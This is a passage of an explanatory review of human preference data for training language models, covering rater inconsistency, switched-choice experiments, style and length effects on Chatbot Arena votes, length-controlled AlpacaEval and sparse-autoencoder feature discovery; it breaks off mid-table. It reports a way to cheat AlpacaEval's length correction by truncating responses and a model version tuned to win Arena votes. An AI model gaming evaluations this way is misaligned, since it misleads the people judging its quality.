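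On average, raters also found the second version milder, with mean harm scores of 79.6 for the first and 64.7 for the second. "Maximize power output" can sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters may have seen a difference that this researcher didn't. Either way, the result is a concern for anyone training a safety model, because a dangerous request got a lower harm score when it was phrased more blandly.

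### What happens to harm verdicts after filtering

The most striking number in the paper is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. What it means depends on how the team defined inconsistency, and here they did not use repeated ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each rater and theme

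$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores}}.$$

Each rater's ratio compares how much their scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across unrelated prompts, and a ratio near 1 means the two are about equal. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient, rather than adding symmetric noise.

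A simpler explanation is that the ratio partly measures strictness. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. One rater scores them 90, 92, 95, 91 and 94, and another scores them 20, 45, 60, 80 and 95. The second rater has a lower average and far more variance within the theme, but may be drawing finer distinctions. Both might repeat their scores next month. Filtering by this ratio can therefore remove discerning raters along with erratic ones, and the verdicts would shift towards "harmful" for that reason alone.

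It is also unclear how the 18.6% was derived. In the appendix's simulation with panels of five raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, or how many verdicts would change if half the raters were dropped at random. The simulation does show that the choice of raters can decide close cases when panels are small. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

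### Asking for the same choice twice

All of this evidence comes from ratings, but preference labels are usually choices between two responses. A rater's use of a scale can drift without changing which response they prefer. If someone scores two responses 87 and 70 in a generous mood and 54 and 37 in a harsh one, they prefer the first response both times. Labels may therefore be more stable than ratings.

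*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one response drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

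About a third of the choices did not repeat, even though these people were judging answers to their own questions, and so had more reason than a hired rater to hold a view, and an AI judge had picked the pairs for their substantial differences. The repeat rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 77% if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" instead of to the other response. In response to the problem, the researchers built and tested their reward model on only the 291 "much better" pairs out of 821 usable judgments.

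### Carelessness and richer noise models

Inattentive raters might explain the inconsistency. One PRISM rater, for example, scored an exact repetition of the prompt at 91, probably without reading it. Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. They show that a rater's age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict the inconsistency ratio. In their statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, and lasting differences between raters account for about a tenth. If a few careless raters caused the inconsistency, the differences between raters should be larger. This evidence is weak, however, because themes also differ in how widely their prompts range in severity, which alone would affect the ratio.

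When raters repeat a choice, carelessness should affect strong and slight preferences about equally, whereas real but weak preferences should flip more often than strong ones. The rates of 73.9% and 58.6% fit the second pattern, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Carelessness and non-attitudes can look identical in the data, but they call for different remedies. Better pay or closer monitoring may help with careless raters, while raters who have no view need a way to say so.

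Another reply is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters. They can extend the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability $\beta_a$ for each rater $a$ and a term for the circumstances of the choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_a\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)] + \gamma c\big).$$

A rater with no preferences has $\beta_a = 0$. If $c$ is 1 when response A appears on the left and −1 when it appears on the right, $\gamma$ measures how much raters favour the response on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise model fails to distinguish problems that need different treatment, such as a missing preference and a badly worded question.

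The reply is right that such a model can represent most of these problems, but fitting it requires data that developers rarely collect. Analysts can estimate the effect of position because positions vary. If every rater reads the same instructions, however, any influence of the wording becomes part of the scores $r$, and analysts can't separate it out. Repeating some items would help them estimate reliability and needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250.

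### Reasons for a choice the rater didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how far raters' explanations of their choices can be trusted. The test adapted choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly switches a person's choice and asks the person to justify it. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half.

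Wu recruited 50 people online to compare responses from HH-RLHF. Each person saw 20 pairs and picked the better response from each. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant one response alone on a new page, under a heading that presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. In four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected.

Participants objected in 18 of the 200 switched trials, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four switches. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised that response for its specific and accurate information and repeated its claim about brightness.

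That is the most dramatic kind of justification, but it wasn't the most common.

| What the justification drew on | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9.0% |

In about a third of the trials, participants described their real choice while looking at the other response. They may have remembered their reasons and not read the page closely. Nine people who raised no objection during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, so a lack of objection doesn't show that a participant missed the switch. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu notes that further checks by people would strengthen the sorting.

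The experiment is more informative about raters' reasons than about their labels. The switch came after the participant had chosen, so an ordinary labelling project would have stored the choice correctly, although Wu regards the 91% of switches that drew no objection as a threat to the training signal. But in 113 of the 200 trials, the written justification was either too vague to use or drew on a response that the participant had turned down. An analyst who took the second kind at face value would attribute the choice to features that the chosen response may not have had.

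This fits a much older result that Wu cites, in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The rightmost pair was almost four times as popular as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Raters' explanations can still suggest features worth testing. Developers who want to train on written reasons would benefit from keeping both responses on the screen while raters write. Many professional labelling platforms already do this, which may make their raters' reasons more reliable than those in Wu's experiment.

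### What raters believe and what they think the question is

Careful raters can also give different labels because they hold different beliefs about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the inland road is better for one who sometimes swerves. Two raters with the same values could therefore give opposite labels if they disagree about how well the car drives.

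The team tested this with clips from a driving simulator. One group of participants first watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. After quality checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that, ties aside, a random person from the crash group would have a more cautious average than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had watched no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on less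 confident answers is unknown.

People who had seen the crash video also wrote more negatively about the car's own skills when asked what it should learn, which suggests that the video didn't just make them nervous about driving in general. Whether the result carries over to text is an open question, but it plausibly could. For example, a rater who thinks a chatbot often invents facts might prefer its hedged answers, while one who trusts it might find the same hedging tiresome.

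If raters' beliefs about what a system can do affect their labels, accurate beliefs should produce better labels. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and an agent crossing a small grid next to a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a rater who assumed it had perfect control led to an average return of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for a rater who knew how unreliable it was. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the system currently does. Leaving out its failures could also shift the labels, but it would be manipulative.

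Raters also need to interpret the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues isolated this factor with a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules before comparing short stretches of driving, so everyone knew what counted as good. A rater can judge a stretch by the points it collects or by how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. Raters using the first standard may prefer a detour past several coins that raters using the second would reject.

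The team tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

- Displaying each stretch's result by one standard, without telling participants to use it, moved their choices towards that standard. Each group had about 40 people.
- Teaching participants to apply a standard worked as well, with ten people in each group. When they moved on to a different game, those who had learned to count points continued to do so, but those who had learned the second standard chose much like people without the training. They also reported more trouble concentrating.
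- Changing only the question moved choices in the intended direction, though the effect was significant only for some standards and settings.

Since the rules fixed the value of every outcome, these shifts show that an interface can change labels without changing what participants value. Closer conformity to a standard didn't always produce better reward functions, and those learned from people trained to count points performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their standards mostly coincide when a language model gives a single response, so the finding applies more directly to long conversations and tasks with many steps.

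When raters judge text, the instructions give them the most latitude. Bai and colleagues, for example, left "helpful" and "harmless" largely undefined. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues in which raters had wide discretion in applying principles like these and used it differently. They also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they learned that the answers would be used to train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Developers can narrow the latitude by asking separately whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written. Raters would then probably agree more often, but partly because the developer had decided for them what makes a response good.

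### Agreement, error and taste

Two people comparing the same pair of responses usually agree somewhat more often than chance. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and about 77% among a separate group of raters. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels in only 56.1% of cases. They had picked the "better" response, whereas the original raters had judged helpfulness or harm, so the different questions may explain part of that disagreement.

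Raters can disagree for different reasons and still produce the same agreement rate. If a pair of responses splits raters three to one in favour of A, every rater might choose A 75% of the time, or three quarters of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. In the third row of the table, which combines the two patterns, three quarters of raters favour A and the rest favour B, but each rater picks the response they don't favour 10% of the time.

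| Why raters disagree | Share of labels for A | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Two groups with fixed tastes | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Two groups, with 10% slips | 70% | 58% | 82% |

The first two rows produce the same labels and the same agreement between raters, so a reward model would learn the same score gap from both. They can be distinguished only by having the same person repeat the choice. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that wavering can account for a good deal of disagreement, at least on that task. It can't explain all of it, since Wu also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which preferences diverged for systematic reasons on more than 30% of examples.

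If raters' choices vary only at random, collecting more labels solves much of the problem. When each rater has a 60% chance of choosing A, a single label favours B 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 labels favours A about 98% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in model responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves, estimated preferences from each, and found the estimates stable, with a reliability above 0.96. Like Bai and colleagues' split-half test, this one can't detect a distortion that affects both halves, such as one caused by the interface.

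A reward model can get a similar benefit by pooling many different pairs. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random 10% of HH-RLHF training pairs, and the accuracy of a small reward model fell by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between winners and losers shrank faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This test is harsher than real indecision, because Wu reversed all of the close pairs and a rater with no preference would reverse only half.

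Collecting more labels doesn't average out lasting differences in taste. If a quarter of users reliably prefer a short paragraph to a bulleted list, more labels will only make the reward model favor lists more consistently, and those users will keep getting lists.

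## How much do length, formatting and tone move votes?

In August 2024 Chatbot Arena's researchers, then part of a group called LMSYS, regressed the site's votes on features that a program can count, such as response length. The site's ranking at the time had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't match many people's experience. The researchers suspected that writing style explained some of this mismatch. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes their correction, called style control.

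### Adding style to the regression

The Arena's ordinary ranking is a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has a strength $\beta$, so A beats B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two responses:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right).$$

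Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's response, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight. The regression estimates the model strengths and style weights together, so wins that the style terms can explain no longer raise a model's estimated strength. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the number of headers, bold passages and lists in the response's Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites display as formatted text.

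Dividing by the sum makes each difference proportional. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens, also 20 tokens apart, differ by 0.33. The formula works oddly for rarer features, since one header against none scores 1, the same as ten headers against none. The final step, normalizing, puts the four features on a common scale so that their weights can be compared. This is usually done by dividing by the standard deviation, and I assume this for the win rates below.

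| Feature | Weight with all four features | Win rate in an even contest with one standard deviation more | Weight without length | Weight without Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | – |

The second column of numbers is each weight converted to a probability with the logistic function. If models A and B are equally strong and format their responses alike, but A's response is one standard deviation longer, A's chance of winning is $\sigma(0.249)$, or about 56%. If it is two standard deviations longer, A's chance is 62%. The effect is smaller when one model is already the favourite. An extra standard deviation of length would raise an 88% chance of winning to only 90%.

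### Why lists seem to matter more when length is missing

The weight on lists is 0.031 when the regression includes length and 0.111 when it doesn't. Responses with more lists also tend to be longer, so a regression without length credits lists with some of length's effect. In a linear regression the relationship is exact, and here it should hold approximately:

$$\text{weight without length} = \text{weight with length} + 0.249 \times d,$$

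where $d$ is how much longer a response tends to be, in standard deviations, when it has one standard deviation more lists and the other variables stay the same. Solving for lists gives $d = (0.111 - 0.031)/0.249 \approx 0.32$. A response with one standard deviation more lists would therefore be about a third of a standard deviation longer, and that extra length accounts for most of the 0.111.

Leaving out all the Markdown features matters much less than leaving out length. It raises the weight on length only from 0.249 to 0.267, because the Markdown features have so little weight. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor, but the 0.249 may include some of the effect of accuracy, which all of these regressions omit.

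### How far the ranking moved

Even small weights on style features can change a ranking when models are close in strength. Five models tied for sixth place before style control. After controlling for all four features, they ranked 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
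| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for Markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus by eight places, while controlling for length alone raised it by only two. The Markdown weights are tiny in the full regression, but they are larger when length is left out, which increases the correction for any model that formats plainly. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th.

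Rank changes of this size show that Grok-2-mini's responses had features that tend to win votes across the site, and that its lead over many other models disappears once the regression accounts for those features. Its wins may still have been deserved.

### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, sorted the chatbot's replies in each conversation into one of five tones. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "negative" meant slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated. The team estimated the weights with and without the length and formatting terms.

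| Feature | Weight with length and formatting included | Weight without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length still had a weight of 0.238 in the full regression, close to its value eight months earlier. The number of emoji had little effect. Friendly responses won more votes than neutral or mildly negative ones. Adding length and formatting to the regression shrank the weights on the neutral and positive tones, which suggests that friendly responses also tended to be longer or more formatted.

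The effect of tone is easy to underestimate from these weights. If the team standardized the tone features like the others, a rare tone gets a small weight even when it strongly affects votes on the few responses that have it. Suppose 2% of responses were negative. The difference between two responses on this feature would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a negative response would be about five standard deviations from one in another tone. A weight of −0.043 would then lower the negative response's chance of beating an otherwise equal response from 50% to about 45%.

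The raw win rates differ far more. Negative responses beat very positive ones only 22% of the time. These figures aren't adjusted for model strength or response content, and a dismissive response may have lost because it didn't help. But very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness. Giving each tone a single weight averages its effect across these prompts and ordinary ones.

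Under the extended controls, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025) that Meta had customized that version of Llama to optimize for human preference, so its fall is unsurprising.

### Later estimates and current controls

The Arena is now a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of the leaderboard data. The style terms still appear to be length and Markdown. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, lists token and Markdown counts as the data for style control. It also reports that the style weights had been fairly stable over time.

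Chen and colleagues had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, has no entry for it and announces no new style weights. The changelog does record two relevant changes:

- In August 2025 the search ranking went back to the plain regression by default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.
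- In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle, which interrupts a user's conversation with a single model. Voters in these battles favoured the response on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the previous turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

Voters on another site also tended to choose longer responses. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes in the company's own chat application, where most users have a college degree and cast only a few votes. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was among the most verbose models and ranked first without controls, but fell to fourth when Scale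 AI controlled for length.

In Scale AI's regression, users also favoured more heavily formatted responses and, more surprisingly, slower ones. The company guesses that people take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but accepts that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, tested how well style alone predicts the winner, using about 98,000 of the votes LMArena had released. The analysis is a personal blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Its regression used 11 simple features, including word count, bold text, and scores for hedging and flattery. Given one winning and one losing case at random, the regression ranked the winning case higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor, and the flattery score had no significant effect.

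Stronger models may write more, so Liu also looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. The figure of 65.6% fell to 58.5%, and the weight on word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent effect of length therefore came from differences between models. Even 0.14 is not a clean estimate of length's effect, because two equally strong models can still give responses of very different quality to a particular prompt.

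Liu reports that style explains about 4% of the variation in votes and takes the remaining 96% as a sign that quality matters. The 4% is McFadden's $R^2$, which compares the log loss of the predictions with that of guessing 50% every time. This statistic stays low whenever choices are noisy, so the remaining 96% isn't evidence that quality matters. If every battle had a favourite with a 70% chance of winning, and an analyst knew which model it was, the statistic would be only 0.12.

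### Controlling for length with an AI judge

Researchers worried about length well before the Arena corrected for it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), the best-known early paper, found that length explained much of what reward models had learned. Other groups responded by training reward models to predict length and quality separately. Later data are less uniform, and longer responses usually win in only some of the datasets that *JudgeProfile* compared.

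Automatic benchmarks had a similar problem. AlpacaEval gives models 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right),$$

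where $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline, $\ell$ the length of a response, $s$ the standard deviation of the length differences and $d_x$ the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh curve flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

The team tested the correction by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

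| Model | Win rate when concise / standard / verbose | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | 9.4% / 15.8% / 23.2% | 21.6% / 30.2% / 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% / 18.3% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 23.7% / 23.2% |

Without the regression-based length correction, adding one sentence to the prompt could nearly triple a model's win rate. The correction removed almost all of this effect for Mixtral but left much of it for GPT-4. It may have missed part of the judge's bias towards length, or GPT-4's longer responses may have contained more useful content.

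The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. In a test with GPT-4's responses, this method yielded a win rate of 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. Dubois and colleagues reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% by penalizing large length weights.

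Length control raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, probably because the AI judge had rewarded length more than people do, or in different cases. The increase doesn't show that people ignore length, because the comparison predates style control and those Arena scores still included any preference voters had for longer responses.

### Is length bias or quality?

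In the rice example, the better response includes advice on cooling the rice quickly, which requires extra words. Other responses are longer because they restate the question or repeat their own conclusion. Both kinds of extra text raise the token count in the same way.

Whether length is a confounder depends on the question. If the question is whether length itself increases votes, the confounders are anything that makes a response both longer and better. For example, LMSYS notes that writing out the steps of a reasoning problem lengthens the response and may also improve it. Its researchers therefore call their analysis observational, and they hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown.

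If the question is which model is better, length is usually a mediator, meaning a step on the path from cause to effect. The model determines the response's length, which then affects the vote. Dubois and colleagues treat length this way. Controlling for it removes any effect the model has on the vote through length, including the effect of useful detail. That is reasonable for comparing models at equal length, but it doesn't measure which model gives better answers when length is unrestricted.

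Length can still confound a comparison of models when its cause lies outside the model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allows developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. If developers of stronger models happened to ask for longer responses, the ranking would reflect both the models' ability and the developers' instructions, and controlling for length would help to separate the two.

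A regression can give length the same weight whether raters care about length itself or about the useful facts that make responses longer. Suppose the amounts of useful facts and padding in responses vary independently and contribute equally to length. The correlation between facts and length is then 0.71. If raters care only about length, with a weight of 0.25, a regression that includes length but not facts will estimate a length weight of about 0.25. If they care only about facts, with a weight of 0.35, the estimate will be about the same, since 0.35 × 0.71 ≈ 0.25.

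Suppose two new models each compete against an average one. The first includes one standard deviation more facts, and the second includes one standard deviation more padding.

| New model | Raters care only about length | Raters care only about facts |
|---|---|---|
| More facts | 54% before control, 50% after | 59% before control, 54% after |
| More padding | 54% before control, 50% after | 50% before control, 46% after |

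The control works perfectly if raters care only about length, but if they care only about facts, it removes half of the informative model's lead and penalizes the padded model for padding that won it no votes. The estimated weight is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from the weight alone which one applies. To distinguish them, the analyst could run a regression that also counts useful facts, or an experiment that adds padding to some responses and facts to others.

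Even if raters like length for its own sake, it isn't obvious that a ranking should ignore that preference. Some people may enjoy a fuller answer as they enjoy a friendly one, and a company choosing a model for its customers might want to know that. Arena can leave the decision to its readers by publishing rankings with and without the effect of length. A reward model has to give each response a single score, so its developer must decide how much length should count. Rewarding length encourages padding, but if the developer removes the whole length effect, a model trained on the score may learn to leave out useful details such as the advice about cooling the rice.

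## What do raters reward when no feature is named in advance?

The Arena regressions tested only features that someone had chosen to count. They could not have shown that voters dislike refusals, because nobody had counted refusals. Researchers can instead search a dataset for ways its responses differ, then test which differences are correlated with winning. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., ICLR 2026) introduces such a method and applies it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment and the Reddit data.

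### Turning two responses into a few features

The method starts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per response, and subtracted one response's list from the other's:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B.$$

Much of what the two responses have in common cancels out. The remaining numbers reflect how the responses differ, but people can't interpret them.

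A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. It is a small network that converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, sets most of the 32 to zero, and tries to rebuild the original numbers from the rest. Leaving out constant terms,

$$z = \text{keep largest}(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = V z,$$

where training adjusts the weights $W$ and $V$ to bring $\hat{e}_\Delta$ as close as possible to $e_\Delta$. On average only four features per pair stay active, so the network does best when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it, with positive values for A and negative values for B. The preference labels play no part at this stage. The 32 features therefore describe the dataset's measurable preferences, and a developer could inspect them before paying a single rater.

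The team trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset. Larger ones produced more redundant features and predicted the labels hardly any better. (Other researchers place a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model itself, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025).)

To name each feature, the team showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values for that feature and asked what distinguished the two responses. They did this five times with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5-mini then read 300 other pairs in which the feature was active and judged whether each description fitted response A better, response B better or neither. The team kept the description whose judgments correlated best with the feature's actual values, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

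This check rules out descriptions unrelated to the feature, but it is not very demanding. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Many descriptions surely do better than that, but Movva and colleagues still call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading examples before relying on one.

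In the last step, the team regressed the labels on one feature at a time, with the difference in word count as a control:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the length difference, both in standard deviations. Raising $z_j by one standard deviation adds $\beta_j$ to the log-odds of winning, which multiplies the *odds* by $e^{\beta_j}$. (The paper's statement that it multiplies the log-odds is a mistake.) In Community Alignment, for example, the average weight on writing in prose instead of a list is −0.37. Since $e^{-0.37} \approx 0.69$, one standard deviation more of this feature lowers even odds to 0.69 to 1, a 41% chance of winning.

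The paper mostly reports a win-rate effect, which is the predicted chance that response A wins when it has more of the feature, minus its chance of winning when B has more, with the difference in length held constant. Because the team assigned the labels A and B at random, the two chances should add up to about 100%. An effect of −31 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time, not that its chance of winning falls from 50% to 19%.

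The team removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding questions. Accuracy might dominate raters' choices on those prompts, and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Two responses could have very similar embeddings even if one lists the fridge life of cooked rice as four days and the other as two weeks. The method can detect a preference for advice or warmth, but it is unlikely to detect a preference for correct answers.

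### How well do the features predict and explain choices?

Movva and colleagues first checked whether the features predict labels, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For comparison, they trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the same labels and fitted a logistic regression directly to the embedding differences.

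| Dataset | Reward model | Regression on embeddings | Regression on the 32 features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

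The average result is good for a model that uses about four active features per pair, but the method works far better on some datasets than others. A simple regression on 32 features captured almost everything the reward model learned from the Arena's subjective prompts, but it missed much more of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF.

Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since the regression on full embeddings reaches only 0.647. One likely reason is that the regression gives each feature the same weight for all prompts. HH-RLHF combines a helpfulness task with a provocation task, and a direct, detailed answer should win in the first and often lose in the second. The regression's single weight averages these opposing effects, while a reward model, which takes the prompt as input, can score such an answer high in one task and low in the other.

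Results on AI judges also suggest that fixed weights miss a lot. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the same kind of autoencoder to predict the choices of three language models, and got AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a neural network they trained on the prompts, responses and choices together reached 0.81 to 0.84. But at most 6 of that network's 32 features had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 18 for the plain autoencoder.

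The second check used reasons that raters had written for some of their choices in Community Alignment. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the reason mentioned any of the four features active in that pair. The reason mentioned at least one in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. For instance, one rater chose a bike route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the active features included one for lists.

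The match shows that the autoencoder picks up differences that raters notice and think worth mentioning. It doesn't show that the regression weights are right, because the judge ignored direction, so a rater's praise for a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". Also, as Wu's switched choices showed, the reasons people give for a choice may not be why they made it.

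Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices in five of the datasets. By the median rating, all 47 had clear descriptions and 41 would help someone understand what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", and their paper doesn't report people checking the descriptions against the response pairs.

### What won and what lost

The five main datasets yielded 125 features with usable descriptions, and 76 of them significantly predicted the labels. The number per dataset ranges from 7 of 22 in the Arena to 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest dataset, so small effects reach significance there more easily. The table shows some of the larger or more interesting effects. Its last column gives the approximate win rate of a response with more of the feature against one with less.

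| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate effect (points) | Pairs where it is active | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
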